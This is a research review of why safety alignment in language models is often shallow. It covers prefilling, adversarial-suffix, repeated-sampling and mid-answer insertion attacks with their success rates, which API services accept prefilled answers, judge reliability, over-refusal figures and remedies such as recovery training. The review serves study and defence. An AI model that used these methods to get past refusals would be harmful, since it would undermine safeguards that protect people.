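# Why safety alignment in language models is often shallow, how it fails, and how it might be deepened

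## How models are taught to refuse, and what "shallow" means

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that makes it decline harmful requests, such as requests to write a scam email or explain how to build a weapon. Researchers call a model with this training aligned, and they call an input or intervention that makes it answer anyway a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are simple, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common cause for a number of them. It calls this cause shallow safety alignment, meaning that the training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few words of its answer. Other researchers have traced refusal to the wording of the request, or to a few parts of the network.

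### One request through the network

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

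π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every token therefore depends on everything before it, including the answer so far. The model is likely to keep refusing after "I cannot" and to answer after "Sure, here is". It calculates the next token the same way if someone else supplied those opening words, a technique known as prefilling.

When a user asks for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, the software places the request inside a chat template, the fixed marker tokens that separate the user's message from the model's answer, and splits the text into tokens. A table converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. In the smallest version of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, this list has 4,096 entries. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position. Each of that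 model's 32 layers adds to the residual stream.

Attention heads and neurons make these additions. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at "email" can bring in information from "scam", so that the numbers there represent a fraudulent email. Each neuron works within one position, computing a single number from the list and adding a fixed pattern to the list, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into next-token probabilities. A forum post, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, gives a rough order of events in which early and middle layers compute whether the prompt calls for a refusal, and middle layers write the result into the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

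A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. To find how far a point lies along a direction, we scale the direction to length one, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products. If the total is high for French text and low for English, the direction distinguishes French from English. A refusal direction likewise distinguishes requests that the model refuses from those it answers.

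Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, while that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

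### From a base model to one that refuses

A base model has learned only to predict text. It may well answer a harmful request, because its training data contain many questions followed by answers. The training of the Llama 2 chat models is an example of how developers change this. Many of the early experiments on refusal used these models.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe response the model should give. Training raised the probability of each token of that response, given the tokens before it. After a few thousand such demonstrations, the team switched entirely to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compared several of the model's own responses and chose the safest. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a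 second network that scores responses, and then trained the chat model to produce responses that score highly. When asked for a scam email, an early version of the model wrote it in full, while the later version declined and explained why.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

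maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the model after SFT, and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at every token.

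KL here is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P · ln(P / Q)

Suppose that only two tokens can open an answer, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the starting model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If at some later position the aligned model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the starting model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence there is about 0.02. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The order of the models matters, and swapping them in the first example gives 1.36. Computing the divergence at each position can show where in an answer two models differ.

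The objective has an exact solution, on which much of the later argument turns:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the ratio π/π_ref itself plays the part of the reward. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), and minimises

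−ln σ( β · ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Developers still use both stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, with 2.1 million SFT examples followed by 150,000 DPO pairs. One of its safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples and 2,203 of the DPO pairs. The criteria for a good response have changed more. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how GPT-5's training multiplied a helpfulness score by an output safety score. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can therefore score higher than a flat refusal.

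All such training balances the risk of answering requests the model should refuse against the risk of refusing requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. Touvron and colleagues found over-refusal in about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, and far more often in a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Words such as "bomb" could trigger these refusals.

Neither stage specifies how far into an answer safe behaviour should reach. Qi and colleagues point out that human annotators do not naturally write demonstrations that begin to comply and then refuse. RLHF scores the model's own responses, and once those reliably open with a refusal, almost none open harmfully, so there is almost nothing to penalise.

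### The hypothesis that training redistributes existing abilities

The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If the starting model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and a refusal 0.4, the reward favours refusal by 2 points, and β is 0.25, then the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of e⁸, from 3:2 to about 1:2,000. The harmful answer is now rare but still possible, and the model may retain all the knowledge needed to write it.

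Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, claim that safety training in general leaves the ability to produce harmful content intact and only lowers the probability of its use. Their own support for this is thin, since they rely on results carried over from reinforcement learning for reasoning and on attacks on a single model with 70 prompts.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment that rewarded models for harmful behaviour during training. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the reward, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces, and safety training had apparently made the harmful behaviour too rare to be reinforced.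 This fits the view that safety training makes harmful behaviour less probable, but it does not show that the chat models were still capable of it.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is an earlier, broader version of this idea. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) objects that the hypothesis's terms are undefined, and instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it has access to the model. On some tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. The tasks were mathematics, translation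 and instruction following, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

Language models give nearly every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so the formula can describe almost any change to a model as a reweighting under some choice of reward. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, address this problem by asking what a model can produce in practice, within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Training that stays close to the starting model mostly reweights behaviour already within reach. Demonstrations with new information, or training that involves search and tools, can bring new behaviour within reach.

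Some findings suggest that post-training changes more than probabilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information available at the position where the model answers. It concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how these models represent a text, but not for the models as a whole.

Redistribution therefore remains a hypothesis about safety training, but it can be tested. If a small intervention brings back competent harmful answers without teaching the model their content, the model must have had the ability all along.

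### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. Qi and colleagues, for instance, used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 label the responses. When there is no attack, they call this share the harmfulness rate.

Two such rates may not measure the same thing. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over repeated attempts, the share of requests on which any of N attempts succeeds, and the share on which any of several variants of an attack succeeds. These measures can differ widely. An attack with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that rates are comparable only if they estimate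 comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. These conditions cover the kinds of request, the attacker's resources and the definition of success.

The labels are also uncertain, because an automated judge usually assigns them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful response reversed between 39% and 88% of these models' correct verdicts. For a judge that flags too much, Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate of harmful responses by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. With the purpose-built classifier, a reported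 60% would become about 50%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and found them barely better than guessing. But they had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on a broader mixture of 400 responses and found much better agreement, with the best judge reaching 92% accuracy. On a second set without refusals, one widely used judge had a precision of only 65%. Judges seem dependable on clear cases but poor on borderline ones, so an attack that draws many samples and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect borderline responses. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision in one comparison, an attack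 of this type fell from the highest success rate to the lowest.

An attack's success rate also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. Some attackers can only send text. Others have white-box access, meaning they can read and change the model's internal numbers, as anyone can after downloading its weights. Some services give customers intermediate access, letting them prefill an answer, adjust the random sampling or fine-tune the model. For example, harmless text wrapped around a response misled Gao's classifier in 3.4% of cases, whereas a search that used the classifier's weights to compute a misleading string of tokens succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

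### Three senses of "shallow"

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to mean that alignment acts on the first few tokens of an answer and leaves later ones much as they were. Here the word also covers two other kinds of weakness.

In one sense of "shallow", refusal depends on surface features of the request. A model may refuse because of a word, tone or format that accompanied harmful requests in training, and fail to refuse the same request in another form. Llama 2 refused harmless requests that contained the word "bomb", which suggests this kind of dependence. A comparison by Yuan and colleagues also suggests it. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a technical question but refused a more openly malicious version that sought the same information.

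The other sense of "shallow" is that refusal depends on a small part of the network. That part may be a single direction in the model's activations, a few attention heads or even one neuron, so someone with white-box access can turn refusal off by changing very little.

A model can be shallow in one of these three senses without being shallow in the others. It could identify harm correctly under any wording but act on it only in its opening tokens. It could break off and refuse halfway through an answer, but every refusal might depend on one direction that an attacker can delete. Refusal could also be spread across thousands of neurons and still depend on a keyword. Each sense therefore needs its own experiments, which the following sections cover in turn, and a fix for one kind of shallowness may do nothing for the others.

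## The first words of the answer decide the rest

The claim that alignment stops after a few tokens comes from experiments by Qi and colleagues on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. In each family, they compared a base model of about 7 billion parameters with the chat model the developer made from it. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Later researchers have tested parts of the claim on newer models and tried to explain why training would produce this result.

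### Comparing aligned models with their base models

The aligned models refused in stock phrases. Across 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of the Llama 2 chat model's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of the Gemma chat model's began with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then prefilled such phrases into the base models' answers. The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully without a prefill, but only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", close to the aligned model's 0%. The Gemma base model's harmful rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%, slightly below its aligned counterpart's 2.1%. With only "I apologize" prefilled, both base models still answered about 14% of the instructions harmfully, presumably because an apology can lead into either an answer or a refusal.

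The base models must have learned this behaviour from ordinary text, in which people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it. The experiment shows that a developer could get nearly all the refusals by making one short phrase likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone. To find out whether Llama 2 and Gemma relied on this shortcut, the researchers measured where in an answer alignment had changed the models' predictions.

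For this they needed harmful answers, which aligned models rarely write, so they had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, answer all 330 instructions. They then gave each pair of models an instruction with a growing portion of its harmful answer, and computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at every position. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Before the answer began, the aligned model predicted a refusal and the base model did not. Some way into the harmful answer, the two models predicted similar continuations.

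A low divergence late in an answer can have another cause, however. Ten words into a sentence about passwords, grammar and subject matter narrow the choice of the next word, so any two competent models will tend to agree more than they did at the start. Prefilling is a more direct test, because it examines what the aligned model goes on to write. Without a prefill, the Llama 2 chat model answered almost none of the instructions harmfully. The researchers supplied the first tokens of each harmful answer and let the model continue:

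| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Five tokens produced most of the effect. After 40 tokens the model still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases, so its training had some influence on later positions. But its 57% rate of harmful answers was not far below the base model's 68.6%.

### How an unlikely answer becomes a likely one

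Qi and colleagues use the product formula for an answer's probability to show how a model can look safe when little about it has changed. Let h be a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. In the extreme case, training reduces the probability of h₁ to 0 and leaves the rest certain to follow:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁) = 0 · 1 = 0

A plain request can no longer produce the harmful answer. But the second factor is still 1, so anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer.

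Two models might each write a certain scam email with a probability of 0.00006. The first opens with "Sure" with probability 0.0001 and then writes the email with probability 0.6. For the second, these figures are 0.01 and 0.006. The two models would look equally safe in ordinary tests, but if an attacker prefills "Sure", the first writes the email in 60% of attempts and the second in 0.6%. Deep alignment, as Qi and colleagues use the term, keeps the probability of continuing low however much of the harmful answer is already written.

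Prefilling sets the first factor, the probability of the opening, to 1. An adversarial suffix, a string the attacker adds to the end of the request, can raise that probability. A program finds the string by search, and it is usually meaningless to a human reader. The usual methods maximise only the probability of a short agreeable opening, because targeting a complete harmful answer would require the attacker to have that answer already, and hundreds of tokens are a difficult target. When attacked with GCG, a widely used method of this type, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 36.5% of Qi and colleagues' instructions and 65.6% of the requests in another collection, AdvBench.

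These results fit the hypothesis, because such a narrow target should not be enough to break deep alignment. They are weaker evidence than the prefilling results, though, because a prefill leaves the request unchanged. The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole answer, and it may also change how the model represents the request.

The remaining attack is to ask repeatedly until the model happens to open with an agreeable phrase, which can work without a prefill or suffix because the software draws tokens at random. Suppose a refusal opens the answer with probability 0.999 and an agreeable phrase with probability 0.001. Fifty attempts then have about a 5% chance of producing at least one agreeable opening. Doubling the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the draws are spread, reduces the odds of a refusal from 999 to 1 to their square root, about 32 to 1. This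 raises the chance over 50 attempts to about 79%.

Qi and colleagues tried an attack that varied the temperature and related settings. It succeeded on 54.9% of their instructions and on 84.3% of a third collection. A higher temperature makes the choice of every token more random, including later ones, so this attack does not isolate the effect of the opening words either.

### Why training leaves later tokens alone

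As the previous section explained, training might affect only the opening because people do not write refusals that begin with compliance, and because a model that always refuses at once never has to recover from a harmful start. A model that rarely starts harmfully also gets little practice at recovering. If it does so in, say, one of every 10,000 answers to harmful requests, then reinforcement learning has only about ten chances in 100,000 such answers to teach it to recover. The KL penalty does not help, because training computes it on the model's own answers too. What the model would do deep inside a harmful answer therefore brings almost no reward or penalty.

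The training objective would favour deep alignment, since the formula for its optimum applies equally to the continuations of any opening. Suppose that the starting model, once it has begun a scam email, breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, and that the reward model scores this 2 points above the finished email. With β at 0.25, the odds of breaking off at the optimum would be e⁸ times higher, rising from 1:99 to about 30:1, so the model would refuse about 97% of the time. But real training falls short of the optimum in situations it hardly ever samples.

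This explanation only partly applies to supervised fine-tuning, where every token of a demonstrated refusal contributes to the loss. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens still teach the model very little, because the base model already predicts them. They call this autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue a text in the direction it has already taken.

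The argument concerns gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when a number inside the model changes, and training moves each weight in proportion to it. To predict a token, the model first gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss is −ln p, and the gradient at that token's logit has the size

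1 − p

Suppose a demonstration opens with "I", and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.1. The gradient on the token's logit then has a size of 0.9. A few tokens later, after "I cannot fulfil your", the base model may give "request" a probability of 0.99, which makes the gradient 0.01. The gradient is therefore 90 times as large for the unexpected opening as for the predictable word.

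Lyu and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem in five steps:

1. They assume that beyond some position in the response, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The assumption covers refusals and harmful answers alike.
2. When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the logits slightly hardly changes the probabilities. A table can list how sensitive each probability is to each logit, and its overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size is below √(2ε), or about 0.14 when ε is 0.01.
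3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the constant C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, then their effect on late probabilities is below C√(2ε).
4. The gradient of −ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, apart from its sign, so each late token contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). The gradient of DPO combines the same kind of term for the preferred and the rejected answer, so a similar limit applies.
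5. A small training step therefore leaves late tokens almost as predictable as before, with a slightly larger ε, and the argument applies again to the next step. After a fixed number of sufficiently small steps, the model's late predictions remain within a chosen distance of the base model's.

The first step is the weak one. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, these probabilities rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports only a weaker form of their assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well.

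At a probability of 0.5, however, the theorem no longer restricts anything, because the limit in the second step becomes 1 and the table's size is below 1 for any set of probabilities. A token with that probability also has a gradient of 0.5 at its logit, more than half that of the surprising "I". There are many such tokens, since one Llama 2 refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long.

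The condition on training steps is also restrictive. Suppose late predictions may move by up to 0.05, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. The condition then limits early predictions to moving by about 0.3, unless the weights affect early positions much more strongly than late ones. Changing the probabilities of two opening tokens from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.99. Training that turns compliance into refusal therefore changes early predictions more than the theorem allows.

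A weaker form of the argument holds even when the base model is unsure of each later token. Averaged over many refusals that share the same preceding text, the gradient at a token's logit is p − q, where p is the model's probability for the token and q is the share of those refusals in which it comes next. If a word follows half the time and the base model gives it a probability of 0.5, the average gradient is zero. A base model that already continues refusals much as the annotators did therefore has little to learn from the later tokens. The prefilling experiment on base models suggests that this is roughly the case, at least for whether the continuation is harmless. Fine-tuning may well still change the style throughout the answer.

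### A rival explanation and its remedy

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also argue that early tokens receive most of the training, but they attribute this to position. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own term. They add that the signal to late tokens weakens because they depend on a longer context. On this view, safety training is incomplete because the later part of the answer has had too little of it.

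The two accounts differ on whether an unexpected token late in an answer should have a large gradient, because it is hard to predict, or a small one, because it comes late. Recovery training, the subject of the next section, supplies such tokens by teaching a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. A few hundred examples have a large effect, which favours the account based on predictability. The argument about long contexts also has a technical problem. A language model of this kind passes every position through the same number of layers, so there is no obvious reason for gradients to fade merely because a token comes late.

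As evidence, Bach and colleagues compare finished models by counting what they call base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests with a prefilled opening, they found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth. On harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. They take the base-favoured tokens at later positions as a sign of unfinished learning.

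The count is hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, some tokens must be base-favoured, even where alignment has worked. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were the end-of-text marker, line breaks and punctuation. Also, the base model came from the Llama 3.1 release and the aligned model from the earlier Llama 3, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with alignment.

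In a second, more informative experiment, Bach and colleagues compared the logits of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model with those of its base model as the chat model wrote. They lowered the logit of each token the base model favoured more, in proportion to the gap. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two points. Because this method amplifies existing differences between the models, the chat model must still have had some preference for safe continuations after the prefilled words, but one too weak to determine the output without help.

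Running two models at once is expensive, so they then trained the effect into a single model. It learned to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model, with an extra penalty on base-favoured tokens in 330 harmful answers. They tested the result with longer prefills on Llama models and on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Prefilling success before | After |
|---|---|---|
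| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, recovery training did almost as well, at 0.8%, but on Qwen 2.5 it left nearly half of the attacks working. The remedy clearly helps, but its success does not settle which explanation of shallow alignment is right, because extra training on later positions would make a difference under either one.

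### Prefilling newer models

The starting rates in that table show that the three newer models were far easier to jailbreak by prefilling than Llama 2 had been. All four models are small, however, and a larger study gives a better idea of recent practice. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefilled opening with five variants of each. A response counted as harmful only if two automated judges both rated it so.

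For almost every model, at least one of the 115 openings succeeded on nearly every request. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six large recent models that the study highlights, still failed on 75% of requests. Part of this success comes from persistence alone, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so prefilling could add little. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking refused plain requests much more reliably, yet a single kind of opening, with its five variants, succeeded on more than 90% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

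Some openings worked much better than others. Across the six large models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, while agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The most effective kind of opening, which created a context where compliance would seem normal, reached 73.7%. The models often recover from a generic agreement, which suggests that their alignment extends somewhat beyond the first two or three tokens. Otherwise, a generic agreement should have been enough to get past it. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Llama 2, because Qi and colleagues took their prefills from actual harmful answers.

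Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before the final answer, so a harmful answer can also begin there. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models, successful attacks typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a success for the attacker, who can read the reasoning.

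GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was harder to attack. Prefilling its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every opening available. The model usually begins its reasoning with a short check of whether the request is allowed. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, success rose to at least 99%. A prefill that imitated the check and declared the request safe reached 92.2%. The model's safety still depended on a short opening passage, though in its reasoning rather than its answer.

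*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes a training method that has a model assess the situation and commit to a decision before it replies. The KL divergence that training causes is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually vanishes. Overwriting the decision made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others. The training also made the reply itself safer, but a few tokens still steered much of what followed.

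Models can also strongly prefer one opening when they are not refusing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token, while the base version spreads it more widely. Forcing the tuned model to begin with any of its 20 most likely tokens barely changed how often it solved the problem. For the base model, the share of correct answers fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth. Training after pretraining can therefore concentrate probability on one opening while making the outcome depend less on it. A large KL divergence at the first token does not by itself prove that alignment is shallow, and the prefilling results are stronger evidence.

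Outsiders cannot repeat the KL measurement on the leading closed models, because it requires the next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model. They can try prefilling only where the provider permits it.

### Which services still accept a prefilled answer

Prefilling began as an ordinary tool for developers. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for enforcing a data format or keeping the model in character during role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support it. With Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, a request can return an error if it prefills the answer or sets the temperature or either of two related sampling controls. These changes restrict both prefilling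 and the variation of sampling settings, though the notes do not present them as safety measures.

According to Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro, OpenAI's service, Amazon's Bedrock and some configurations of Google's Vertex AI also reject prefilled answers. Other services still accept them. DeepSeek offers prefilling as a test feature and also lets customers supply the reasoning text, according to its *Chat Completions API* documentation. In August 2026, Huawei Cloud documented a similar function for models it hosts. LiteLLM is a software library that connects to many providers, and its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* also lists the French company Mistral as accepting prefilled answers.

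A provider that rejects prefilled answers blocks one way to give its model a harmful opening, but doesn't change how the model would continue from one. Adversarial suffixes and repeated requests may still produce such an opening, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can write one themselves.

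## Failures later in the answer, and training models to recover

The most direct way to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening is to train it on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This training works well against short harmful openings but less well when the harmful text is much longer or comes later in the answer, so researchers have tried other methods.

### Safety recovery examples

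Qi and colleagues wrote safety recovery examples, a kind of demonstration that human annotators do not produce. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r, which may begin mid-sentence. The result is not coherent English, since the first step of a set of instructions may be followed directly by "I cannot fulfill your request". The harmful tokens serve only as context, so training raises the probability of the refusal that follows them without teaching the model to write them.

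The researchers minimised

α · average of [−ln π(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + (1 − α) · average of [−ln π(y′ | x′)]

The first average is the loss on refusals. In the second, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it, so this term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. The weight α was 0.2. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. With a fixed k, the model might have learned to refuse only at one position.

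The safety data consisted of 256 triplets of request, harmful answer and refusal. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection. Meta has not released the full process behind Llama 2's alignment, so Qi and colleagues could not repeat it with the new examples included. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished 7-billion-parameter chat model further, and then repeated their earlier attacks:

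| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

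Half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusals, so the improvement might have come just from extra training on refusals. A later experiment by Lyu and colleagues makes this unlikely, at least for prefilling. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same 256 requests and refusals without any harmful openings, and a 25-token prefill still succeeded on 75.3% of requests. When they included the openings, the same prefill succeeded on 3.8%.

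Suffix attacks remained a problem, succeeding on nearly one request in five, perhaps because the suffix also weakens the model's tendency to recover.

Recovery also becomes less reliable as the harmful opening grows. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They used the beginnings of these answers as prefills for a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with recovery training. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only 47% to 61% of the time after 500, depending on the set of requests. The training still helped at that length, since the model without it refused at most 1.3% of the time.

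### A harmful passage in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is an incomplete goal. According to their theory of autoregressive consistency, a model tends to continue in line with the text so far, so a harmful passage should have about the same effect wherever it appears. To test this, they cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Prefilling is the special case where the cut comes before the first word.

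The attack succeeded on more than 75% of requests with both the Llama 2 chat model and Gemma 2 9B. Longer passages generally worked better, but even ten harmful tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

The researchers then compared three kinds of further training for Llama 2, using the same 256 triplets. The table gives attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens, placed either inside a refusal or at the start of the answer:

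| Further training | Inside, 25 | Inside, 100 | Start, 25 | Start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

With ordinary refusal training, the model was no safer when a partial refusal came before the harmful passage than when nothing did. Training the model to recover from harmful openings also helped with harmful text inserted later, cutting the attack success rate for 25-token insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%. That is still almost five times the rate for a prefill of the same length. The model had apparently learned to recover from harmful text in general, but it did so more reliably at the start of an answer, where that text had appeared in training.

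The size of this gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the recovery training used harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length, so it may have been weaker than the original method. Second, Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This measure counts harmless rambling as a successful attack and favours training that teaches a model stock phrases. Their rates are therefore not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge.

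Anyone who can insert text into the middle of an answer can usually prefill its opening too, so insertion gives an attacker little extra against a model without recovery training. Insertion is mainly useful for testing what recovery training has taught a model. Qi and colleagues' definition of deep alignment requires a model to stop after any length of harmful answer, but it does not cover harmful text that follows a refusal, so a model could meet the definition and still fail this test.

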